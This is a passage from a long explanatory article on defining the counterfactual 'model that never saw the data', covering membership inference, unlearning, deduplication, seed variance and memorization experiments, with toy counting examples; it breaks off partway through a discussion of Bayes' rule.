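# What it means for a model to have never seen a piece of data

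## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train one by starting with random numbers, called weights, and adjusting them step by step until the predictions fit a large collection of text. The finished model consists only of these weights, and nobody can look up in them what text it was trained on. To find out how a piece of data affected a model, researchers instead ask how the model would behave if it had never seen that data.

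Several lines of research depend on this question. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A record is one item as stored, such as a document, a sentence or an image. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed given records from the training data. Counterfactual memorization is how much better models predict a record, on average, when it was in their training data than when it was not. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, the forget set, had not been in its training data, while it keeps what it learned from the rest, the retain set. Each of these compares the trained model with a reference model that stands for "never saw it". The reference model is usually described as "the same model, retrained without the data", but it is far from obvious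 that this description picks out one model.

People need an answer for different reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives individuals a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, for example after they withdraw consent. An organisation that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process it that the person wants copies erased. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024), counts membership inference among the attacks that threaten privacy. Authorities might order a developer to retrain a model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. In copyright disputes, an author who types half an article into a model and gets the other half back word for word will conclude that the developer trained on it. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by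 "training set inclusion" under language models?*, points out that even a court that had all the training data would need a definition of what to search for. Anyone who reports a test score needs to know what the model would have scored if the questions had not leaked into its training data. A developer that filters out dangerous material has to decide what counts as dangerous. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether forgetting how to make bombs covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry.

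### The standard definition

Write D for the training data, A for the training algorithm and s for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Training produces the model A(D, s). Let X be the data whose absence is in question: a record, a set of records, a work or a fact. The standard reference model is then

A(D ∖ X, s)

which is what the same algorithm produces from D with X taken out. A reference model made this way is a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to keep the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this target with a precisely specified X, and to find other words for making a model refuse questions or suppress a topic.

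The formula can't be computed until three of its terms are defined. X could mean only the record that a person complained about, that record and its copies, or every sentence that reveals the same fact. "The same algorithm" could refer to different runs once the data have changed. Two models could count as the same when their weights agree, when their outputs agree, or when the distributions of their outputs over many runs agree.

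### A model that predicts by counting

A toy model with no random parts shows how much depends on X alone. It is trained on ten sentences that begin "the code is", and it gives each ending a probability equal to its share of the ten. Six sentences read "the code is 9020". The other four end in 4417: the record in question, "the code is 4417"; one exact copy; and two near-copies, "the code is now 4417" and "the code is still 4417". The two near-copies are the record's near-duplicate family, meaning the records that are almost but not exactly the same as it.

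| Training data | Sentences ending in 4417 | All sentences | Probability of 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Without the record | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Without the record and its exact copy | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Without the record, its exact copy and its family | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Record replaced by another 9020 sentence | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

Every row after the top one could arguably be called "the model that never saw the record". Depending on the row, the effect of having seen it is 0.07, 0.15, 0.40 or 0.10. The person whose code is 4417 would be unlikely to accept 0.33 as the answer, since that model has still been trained on the same words. Replacement is appealing in practice because it keeps the amount of training data constant, but the new sentence supports 9020, so part of the drop to 0.30 comes from adding that sentence rather than from removing the old one.

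The choice of what to compare matters just as much. 9020 is the most likely ending in all five models, so a test that compares only the top answers finds no effect of the record. Comparing the stored counts, which are this model's weights, can show a difference that no user could notice. For example, a model that had read two sentences with 4417 and three with 9020 would store different counts from the full model but give exactly the same probabilities.

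### Finding the copies

In a corpus of billions of documents nobody can pick out the copies by eye. The standard tools work with n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). If whole words serve as tokens, "the code is 4417" contains three 2-grams: "the code", "code is" and "is 4417". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

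J = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

where a and b are the two sets of n-grams. The record and "the code is now 4417" share two 2-grams out of five, so J is 0.40. The record and "the code is 9020" share two out of four, so J is 0.50. By this measure the sentence with the wrong code is the closer relative! Short sentences exaggerate the effect. Two fifty-word texts that differ in a single word in the middle share 41 of 51 5-grams, which gives 0.80, a common threshold for calling them duplicates. Still, the measure is about wording, and a person who wants a fact gone cares about something else.

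Checking every pair of documents would take far too long, and MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids it. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that is as good as random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Across two documents taken together, every distinct n-gram has the same chance of producing the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum only if a shared n-gram produced it, and so the probability of a match equals J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature. The program then cuts the signatures into r bands of b numbers each and looks only at pairs that agree on the whole of at least one band. A pair with similarity J comes up with probability

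1 − (1 − J^b)^r

so very similar pairs nearly always surface and dissimilar ones hardly ever do. In between, the method leaks. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used eight bands of eight numbers. With those settings the search finds a pair at J = 0.9 with probability 0.99, but a pair at 0.8 with probability only 0.77. Partial overlap escapes as well: after the duplicates had gone, a separate check of 2,944 sampled documents found 180 that were at least half contained in the training data.

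Deduplication removes such copies before training, usually keeping one from each group. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made the classic measurement of how common these copies are. They searched four English datasets, including C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web documents whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared verbatim 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its held-out validation set. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4, 13.63% of a collection of news articles and 0.39% of Wikipedia. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933.

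Many of these texts came from machines filling in templates. Two flight advertisements, one for travellers from Canada and the other for travellers from the USA, differ only in the country, dates and airports. Whether they count as copies depends on why someone wants to know. Lee and colleagues used 5-grams and then a stricter check called edit similarity. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer text, subtracted the result from one, and required a score above 0.8. On this measure "the code is now 4417" scores 0.80 against the record and "the code is 9020" scores 0.75, so the order of the two neighbours is reversed, but neither passes the threshold.

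Developers now routinely deduplicate their training data. For the web pages behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, removing exact copies cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and a MinHash pass with a full Jaccard check cut those to 9.8 billion. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes exact copies, then uses MinHash to find possible near-copies and edit distance to confirm them. It skips the confirmation for some very long documents and very repetitive groups, even though this means deleting some text that isn't duplicated. In the toy corpus, removing exact copies would make "without the record" and "without the record and its exact copy" the same request, but the near-copies would remain. Remaining copies seem to matter in practice. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorization of texts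 repeated up to about 100 times in the original data but not of texts repeated more often, and suggested that the filters had missed some of the copies.

Checks for test contamination also use n-grams, but developers set different cut-offs. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words; Liu lists 50 characters for GPT-4 and eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu also gives a very inclusive definition of membership, under which a text belongs to a dataset if it shares even one n-gram with any record. When n is the full length of the text, only verbatim copies count. When n is 2, all ten toy sentences share "the code" with the record, so deleting every match leaves the model with nothing to count.

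### Random seeds and the choice of run

Unlike the counting model, a neural network trained twice on identical data ends up with different weights and somewhat different outputs. Its weights start at random values, and training goes through the data in random order. Each training step shifts the weights in a direction that depends on their current values, so early differences persist to the end. The units inside a network also have no fixed roles. Swapping two of them, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. The size of the difference between runs is the seed variance, and it can be large. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, measured the similarity of internal representations on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.993 between an original and a retrained model with the same seed, and 0.431 between retrained models with different seeds.

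Suppose that training in the toy example reads only five of the available sentences, and that the seed decides which. Without the record, nine sentences remain, three of them ending in 4417. Retraining now gives 4417 a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the seed. The average is 0.33, but no single run gives that value. The chance that a run gives 0.4 is 10 in 21 whether or not the record is in the data, so a model that gives 0.4 to 4417 is not evidence for or against the record having been in its training data.

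Definitions in the literature switch between a single training run and the distribution of possible runs. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) first defines the goal as a model as close as possible to "the retrained model", but its next definition requires two distributions of models to be equal. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) explicitly treats any one retraining as "one realization of retraining, not a unique counterfactual", and disregards differences smaller than those between two retrainings. Chance also enters through the run that produced the original model, since *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning results can change with that run's seed.

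The formal version in Yoon and colleagues works with distributions throughout. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as models retrained without X. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance, and the gap may be one between weights or one between behaviours. A popular way to state it comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models,

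P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. The five-sentence toy shows what δ is for. Take the model trained on all ten sentences and leave it unchanged, as a do-nothing attempt at unlearning. With the record in the data, one run in 42 gives 4417 a probability of 0.8. No run without the record can do so. However large ε is, the inequality therefore fails unless δ is at least 1/42.

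Using the same seed s on both sides does not determine the run either, because removing a record changes the shuffled order and the batches. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of retraining: running the same algorithm on the data without the deleted rows, and replaying the original run with those rows in place but without effect. In its tests on a small language model, the two produced different weights. The paper treats neither as correct for every purpose and calls only for researchers to state which one they are aiming for before they claim to have achieved it.

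### One treatment, one version

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. In causal inference, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between two potential outcomes: what would happen to that person with the treatment and what would happen without it. This difference is defined only if each condition has a single outcome for that person. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) illustrates this requirement, part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, with an imaginary trial of cycling for weight loss. Everyone in the treated group rides 30 miles a week, but some ride over hills and others on the flat, and the researchers do not know who does which. For a person who would lose weight only on the hills, the effect of cycling is undefined until the terrain is specified. A narrower definition of the treatment solves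 this, but the results then apply to fewer situations.

In medicine, the treatment normally comes in several versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* observes that donor livers differ in quality, while going without a transplant has only one version. With training data, the untreated side has several versions. The model that saw X exists, and anyone with access can test it, but "the model that never saw X" could mean several different models, and the counting example alone produced four.

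The assumption also requires that the effect of a treatment on one person does not depend on who else receives it. Copies violate this requirement. Removing the toy record lowers the probability of 4417 by 0.07 if its three relatives are still in the data. If they are already gone, the record is one sentence in seven, and removing it lowers the probability from 0.14 to 0, which is about twice the effect.

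### The closest possible world

Philosophers study such claims in the general form "if A were the case, C would be the case." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), arguably the most popular account is that the claim is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds where A is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest ones differ least from the actual world. Of the two philosophers most associated with the account, Robert Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, while David Lewis held that worlds can tie for closest.

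The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out the dispute with an example that Lewis took from W. V. Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. It doesn't sound true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that Verdi would have been French. Yet if a single world where they are compatriots is closest to ours, one of these claims must be true. Stalnaker replied that "closest" is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the claims true, but nothing settles which way is right. His side also has an argument from probability. Most people say that a fair coin nobody ever flips would have had a 50% chance of landing heads if flipped, and the same chance of landing tails. The claims that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails cannot both be true, and their chances add up to 100%, which is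 hard to explain unless one of them must be true.

"If the model had never seen the record" has the structure of the Bizet example. The smallest change to the dataset deletes one record and leaves its copies, but the smallest change to history might be that nobody ever wrote the sentence, so there would be no copies. If the two changes are equally small, then for Lewis it is true neither that the probability of 4417 would be 0.33 nor that it would be 0. For Stalnaker, each is true on one way of making the question precise. On either account, a researcher who wants a number has to say which change is meant, and the right choice can vary with the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about context with another example from Quine. In a conversation about Caesar's brutality, we can say that he would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge in the Korean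 War, while in one about his choice of weapons, we can say that he would have used catapults.

Chance raises a separate difficulty. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin, 2024) observes that the standard potential-outcome model follows Stalnaker in assuming that each patient either would or would not be cured by the treatment. Lewis objects that if a patient would have some chance of a cure and some chance of none, then "would be cured" is false because the treatment could fail, and "would not be cured" is false because it could succeed. Lin constructs a theory of causal inference that drops the assumption but keeps the main applications. Training runs fit both views. If the seed and every other detail of the run are fixed, a model retrained without a passage either recites it or does not. Over many seeds, perhaps three models in ten recite it. On Lewis's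 view, it is then false that a model retrained without the passage would recite it and also false that it would not, so the result to report is the rate of three in ten.

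## Four hundred models, each trained on a random quarter of the documents

A researcher who can't single out one reference model can train many of them and average the results. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition of this kind for classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" to an image. Let S be the training set and S∖i the same set without example i, which consists of an image x_i and its label y_i. The memorization of the example is

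mem(A, S, i) = P(model trained on S gives x_i the label y_i) − P(model trained on S∖i gives x_i the label y_i)

where the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If 95% of the models trained with a blurry photograph label it correctly, but only 10% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score is above some constant such as 0.5.

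Feldman wanted to explain why accurate classifiers memorize. Image collections contain many rare kinds of picture, some with only a single example. One example isn't enough to show whether a picture belongs to a rare kind that will appear again or is a one-off that won't, and a classifier that ignores both is less accurate.

Measuring the score directly takes a lot of compute, because every example needs its own set of models trained without it. For 50,000 images and an error of 0.1, that comes to about five million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images, so that every model served as a "with" model for some images and a "without" model for the others. A few thousand runs were then enough to score every image. The resulting score measures something slightly different, which is an image's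 effect when it joins a random part of the dataset instead of all the rest.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried this method over to text. For a document x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) given that x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x) given that x is not in S]

where S is now a random subset of the documents, E is the average over subsets and training runs, and M measures how well a model predicts x. They used per-token accuracy for M: the share of tokens that the model guesses correctly when it is given the true text up to that point. To estimate the score, they took the mean accuracy of the models whose subset contained x and subtracted the mean accuracy of the others.

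The experiment used the first 2,097,152 documents from each of three datasets of news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia (Wiki40B). For each dataset, 400 models of about 112 million weights were trained, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300 or so. Each model was trained for 60 passes over its quarter, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Large language models usually make far fewer passes over their data, so the scores are probably higher than in ordinary training.

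Unusual texts scored highest. A 1937 news agency report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.6546, so models trained with it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it. A soup recipe scored 0.5755. Two templated articles about new stock options, one for a property company and one for a clothing retailer, scored only 0.0361 and 0.0356. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). By contrast, measures based on what a model generates rise with the number of copies. Some garbled texts also scored low because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

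Averaging across models removes much of the randomness of training. When Zhang and colleagues compared separate sets of models, the document rankings were nearly the same even with only 96 models in each set.

### What the other 300 models had read

It deals less well with copies. Suppose that x has k near-copies elsewhere in the dataset. A model trained without x lacks any one of them with probability 0.75, and it lacks all of them with probability

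0.75^k

If a document x has eight near-copies, the chance that a model's training subset contains none of them is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. So only about 30 of the 300 models trained without x also trained without any of its near-copies. A typical one trained on two of the eight, 60 times each. With 20 near-copies, the expected number of models that trained on none of them drops below one. The calculation assumes that documents enter the subsets independently, and Zhang and colleagues checked that their sampling was very close to independent.

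For small families, a researcher could average over just those 30 models to get a reference trained on neither the document nor its relatives. This reference would be noisier, and the researcher would first have to decide which documents belong to the family.

Smaller subsets make it more likely that a model trained without x also lacks its near-copies, but they change the effect being measured, because a single document matters more in a small corpus. With the 70% subsets that Feldman and Zhang used, a model trained without x would lack all eight near-copies less than once in 10,000 times. With 5% subsets, it would lack them 66% of the time. The counting model from the previous section shows how the effect changes. When it is trained on all the available sentences, adding the record raises the probability of 4417 from 0.33 to 0.40. When it is trained on a random five, adding the same record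 raises the average probability from 0.33 to 0.47, which is twice the effect, although the record's relatives are also the same. And of the five-sentence samples that lack the record, only one in 21 also lacks its copy and near-copies.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws fresh training data from a language defined by a known probability distribution instead of using subsets of a fixed dataset, but nobody has such a distribution for web text.

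Near-copies in the reference models' training data are a problem for some purposes but not others. Zhang and colleagues wanted to set aside what they call common memorization, such as the fact that Paris is in France, and find information that a model could have got from only one document. For that purpose, the near-copies belong in the training data. They also belong there when a developer wants to know what it would lose by dropping one of ten printings of a news story.

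Comparison with a reference model also helps avoid counting predictable text as memorized. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that tests which only check whether a model can complete a passage assume that it could not have done so without training on that passage. That assumption is reasonable for long, complex passages but less so for short or simple ones. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a trained model of 32 billion weights with a reference model on Python functions. The trained model reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that the trained model reproduced and the reference model did not.

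For privacy or copyright, near-copies in the reference are a defect. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how large this defect can be in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They took GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, and trained it further 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand records were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each with five versions of the answer: the true one and four copies with one token replaced by a random one. Each record's score was the drop in the model's prediction error on it when it was in the training data. The score averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. Although the score ranked the records with near-duplicates as less memorized, they were easier to extract. When the researchers gave the models the questions, the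 answers for these records scored 0.363 on BLEU, a measure of how much their wording overlapped with the originals, against 0.070 for unique records.

This is expected, because each run included half of the records. For a record with four near-copies, only one in 16 of the models trained without it also lacked all four copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses a stricter definition that would exclude the other 15. It doesn't count a text as unseen if the training data contains a near-duplicate, whether or not the text itself was there.

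Averaging over all the tokens of a document can also hide a personal detail. Even in a deduplicated version of C4, Zhang and colleagues found web pages that a school-reunion site had generated from a template, each about a named person. These pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04. They are nearly identical apart from the name and the school, so a model could learn which school a person attended, a link that person may want erased, and gain very little accuracy on the page as a whole.

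The same set of models can at least reveal that a family of related records exists. Meeus and colleagues computed how training on each record affected the model's predictions for that record and every other. For a unique record, the effect of training on the record itself was on average nine times the next largest effect, while for records with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3. The method also found two similar pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Training on one improved the prediction for the other by 0.6681, slightly more than training on that other picture itself (0.6680). This search finds related records by their effect on the model, which n-gram matching can't do, but it needs hundreds of training runs.

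### Inserting text at random

Copies are easier to control when researchers write or choose the text and add it to the corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, trained language models in pairs. They trained the standard model of each pair on a web corpus, and the perturbed model on the same corpus with passages from books, biographies, chat logs and test questions inserted between the documents. The eight main models had 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting anything, they deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer texts, and dropped test questions already in the corpus. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

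The project used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, so repeating it 400 times was not feasible. Wei and colleagues averaged over texts instead of models, and aimed for more than 1,000 texts of each kind at zero copies and at one copy. The two references for comparison are the zero-copy texts in the perturbed model and the standard model, which was trained on none of the inserted texts.

The table shows how well a simple form of membership inference worked on passages from little-read books. The attack guesses that a text was in the training data if the model predicts it well. Each figure is the chance that the attack ranks a random inserted passage above a random passage with zero copies, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

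| Copies inserted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, 8 billion weights | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Perturbed, 1 billion weights | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

The standard model was trained on none of these passages, so its scores differ from 0.5 only because of which passages chance put in which group. The 0.539 for a passage inserted once is hardly distinguishable from that variation. With 64 copies, the test identifies the inserted passages almost perfectly in the larger model. Wei and colleagues treat their test results as lower bounds on memorization, and a better attack might find traces of single copies.

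On nearly all the tests, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, even though the insertions were the same. This fits the counting model and suggests that Zhang and colleagues would have found smaller effects if their models had trained on each full dataset. In the insertion experiments, the final model showed no memorization of texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, so a model that saw a text early can be indistinguishable on these tests from one that never saw it.

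Even here, some data that was meant to be absent was partly present in training. One of the inserted test sets, ELLie, checks whether a model can fill in words that a sentence leaves out. The standard models scored close to zero on it, while the perturbed models scored above 50%, even on items with zero copies. Many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Items were randomly assigned to groups one by one, so an item with zero copies could share its first sentence with an item that had 16. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study the effect of repetition. Keeping related items together during random assignment would have prevented this.

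The biographies show a milder version of the problem. They describe invented people but follow a single template, and the perturbed models assigned even the zero-copy biographies a higher probability than the standard models did. Comparing inserted biographies with zero-copy ones in the same model therefore isolates what the model learned about particular people, while comparing the perturbed model with the standard one also includes what it learned about the template. Both comparisons are valid, but privacy complaints are usually about what a model learned about particular people.

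Training on a close variant of a test question can also make a model do worse on that question. WinoGrande is a test made of paired sentences in which a small change of wording flips the correct answer. The researchers inserted at most one sentence from each pair into the training data. The perturbed models then did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen at all, so the questions a model never saw fall into two groups with different scores.

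Wei and colleagues also trained two models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, on paraphrases. If a biography was due to appear 16 times in the training data, for example, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 16 different versions that kept all the facts, so these models never read the original wording. In one test, a model saw a biography with one fact missing and had to pick that fact from a list. The 8-billion-weight model trained on exact copies got 100% right, and the one trained on paraphrases got 89%. When the question gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate for biographies that appeared many times, whether as copies or paraphrases. The models trained on paraphrases are a fair reference for a model that never saw the text of a biography, but not for one that never saw its facts.

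Paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had no such effect. Both models still scored at chance on the original questions, about the same as standard models trained on the same amount of data.

Putting many experiments into one training run works only if they don't interfere with each other. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models that each received only the copyright, privacy or test-set material, and these behaved like the model that had received everything. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also combines experiments in a single run, testing leaked test questions, invented facts and deliberately poisoned data in models of 179 million to 2.7 billion weights.

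### Estimates from one or two runs

Inserted text can't settle what a model learned from documents that were in its corpus all along. For that, Lesci and colleagues borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which needs only one training run with saved checkpoints. Take the batch of texts that training used at step g, and let Y_c(g) be the average log-likelihood of these texts at a later checkpoint c (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives them, so higher is better). Let Y_c(∞) be the same average for held-out texts that training never used. The estimated memorization is

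[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Suppose the batch improves from −900 just before step g to −860 at the checkpoint, while the held-out texts improve from −910 to −880. The batch gained 40 and the held-out texts gained 30, so the estimate is 10. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally if training had skipped the batch. The batch can be easier to begin with, as it is here. The method also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it.

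Near-copies of the batch's texts affect this estimate. If the model trained on some before step g, it already predicts the batch better, which leaves less room for improvement. If it trains on them between step g and the checkpoint, its predictions of the batch improve for a reason unrelated to step g, and the estimate is too high unless the held-out texts have just as many near-copies in the training data. Lesci and colleagues reduced the problem by using models trained on deduplicated data.

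These were the Pythia models, eight open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The estimates came from about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorized more and for longer, and the smallest had no lasting memorization. The effect of a batch levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on it. At the end of the first pass through the data, many earlier batches no longer had a statistically detectable effect, and the last batches had the strongest effects.

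Lesci and colleagues call the average used by Zhang and colleagues "architectural", because it describes what a kind of model tends to memorize across many training runs. Their own estimate applies to one particular model, but it covers only groups of texts, because a single text has no comparison group that is reliably like it. Neither method can show a person what this released model learned from their own document, which is probably what they would most like to know.

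*TRAP* (2026) gets closer with two models, a target and a reference, trained the same way on opposite halves of a random split of the data. For any text in the target's half, the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods is an unbiased estimate of the text's counterfactual memorization when each text has a 50% chance of inclusion, meaning the estimate would be right on average over many splits and runs. The estimate from a single pair still depends on its particular split and seeds, and the reference's half may contain near-copies of the text.

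## Retraining after deleting every passage the model could recite

When documents are left out of a model's training data at random, near-copies of them usually stay in. Researchers can instead delete chosen text, along with whatever resembles it, and train again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected passages that a model could recite, deleted them from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still recited about 40% of the deleted passages, even though every exact copy was gone.

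The experiment compares a definition of membership with a test for it. Under the definition, described earlier, a text is an n-gram member of the dataset if the two share even one n-gram. Checks for near-copies usually require more than one match. Liu and colleagues chose the laxer rule so that any mistakes would lead them to count too many texts as members rather than too few.

The test is exact completion. Split a text x into a prompt p and a continuation s of equal length. A model M completes x exactly if

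M(p) = s

when M outputs its most probable token at every step. An author who types in half an article and waits for the other half is applying this test.

The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a base model.
2. Prompt it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and collect the 50-token passages that it completes exactly.
3. Slide a 50-token window over the whole corpus, and delete the window wherever it shares an n-gram with any collected passage. When n is 50, this removes only exact copies.
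4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and ranged in size from about 300 million to 2.8 billion weights. The training data was 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. The table gives the results for the model with 1.6 billion weights, which completed 151,598.

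| What the filter deleted | Share of corpus kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (n = 50) | 99.95% | 40.07% |
| Anything sharing a 20-gram | 99.38% | 7.96% |
| Anything sharing a 10-gram | 98.38% | 2.59% |
| Anything sharing a 5-gram | 69.05% | 1.09% |

The other sizes gave similar figures, 40% to 48% after exact deletion and 1.0% to 1.8% with the 5-gram filter. Even with 100-token passages, the retrained model still completed 43% after exact deletion. Counting completions that differ from the original by up to five tokens raises the 40% to 54%. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 210 billion tokens, and that model completed 74.4% of the deleted sequences. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the corpora differ, but six times as much text probably contains more near-copies.

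An unlearning method that matched retraining perfectly would therefore produce a model that still recites many of the passages the method was meant to remove. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on unlearning alone to ensure that a model never outputs some text.

The 5-gram filter in the last row of the table deleted about 10.4 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the 7.6 million in one copy of each collected passage. Hardly any of the deleted text can have been a copy of those passages. The resulting model never saw the passages, but it also never saw nearly a third of the corpus, so comparing it with the base model can't separate the effect of removing the passages from the effect of removing so much other text.

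### The same deletion with five seeds

Liu and colleagues repeated the retraining to see how much the results depended on chance. After exact deletion, the number of passages completed was fairly stable, at 60,035 to 66,077 in each of five runs, but only 34,185 passages were completed in all five. So at least one other run failed on about 45% of the passages that a typical run completed. For such a passage, a researcher can report at most how often a retrained model recites it.

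Chance also inflates the apparent effect of deletion. The base model scores 100% on the collected passages because Liu and colleagues collected exactly the ones it completed. A second base model, trained on the same full data with another seed, would have missed some of them. They didn't train one, but as a rough guide, the second of their retrained models completed 82% of the passages that the first had completed. If two base models agreed about as well, about 18 points of the 60-point drop would come from the change of seed, and only about 42 from the deletion. This doesn't affect the finding that the retrained models still complete many of the deleted passages.

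### What the surviving passages were

Many of the passages the model could still recite after exact deletion and retraining were boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's stock questions about a family's coat of arms or a study-guide site's citation format. Others were well-known texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution.

To find out where the model had learned the passages it could still recite, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text within 20 token edits of them. The search took so much computation that they show it for only six passages, and it found near-copies of all six. One web page quoted the Sixth Amendment with an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". Another left out a comma and wrote "state" without a capital. Either change breaks the 50-token match, so the exact filter left both quotations in the corpus. The model could still recite the clause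 that makes the Constitution the supreme law of the land even after the 20-gram filter, so it must have put the clause together from shorter or altered quotations.

The passages the model could still recite after stricter filtering were of a different kind. With the 10-gram filter, many came from a site that prints a slide show's title and repeats it as the first line of the transcript, so the prompt already contains the answer. With the 5-gram filter, they included the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of consecutive dates.

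Liu and colleagues used three rough measures to separate such patterns from memorized text. They checked whether the original GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on other data, completed the same passages. They did the same with a model of their own, trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. Finally, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each continuation followed a pattern. All three measures rose as the filter became stricter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of them cleanly separates patterns from memorized text. The first two are especially weak for famous text such as the Constitution, which is so common online that any model trained on web pages may have memorized it.

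One of the 21 examples printed for the 5-gram filter, a numbered list of American presidents with their years in office, doesn't fit the description "predictable pattern." Given a prompt that stopped partway through John Adams's dates, the model went on to Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and got the years right, which it couldn't have done just by counting. The filter had deleted every window that shared five consecutive tokens with the list, which presumably covers most lists in the same format, so the model probably learned the dates from differently worded sentences. Deleting a third of the corpus didn't remove these facts, which is a problem for someone who wants a fact gone, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a passage gone.

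*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the experiment as a sign that researchers may greatly overestimate memorization when they ignore a model's ability to generalize. The paper explains the danger with Bayes' rule. For a prompt p and a continuation s,

P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p)

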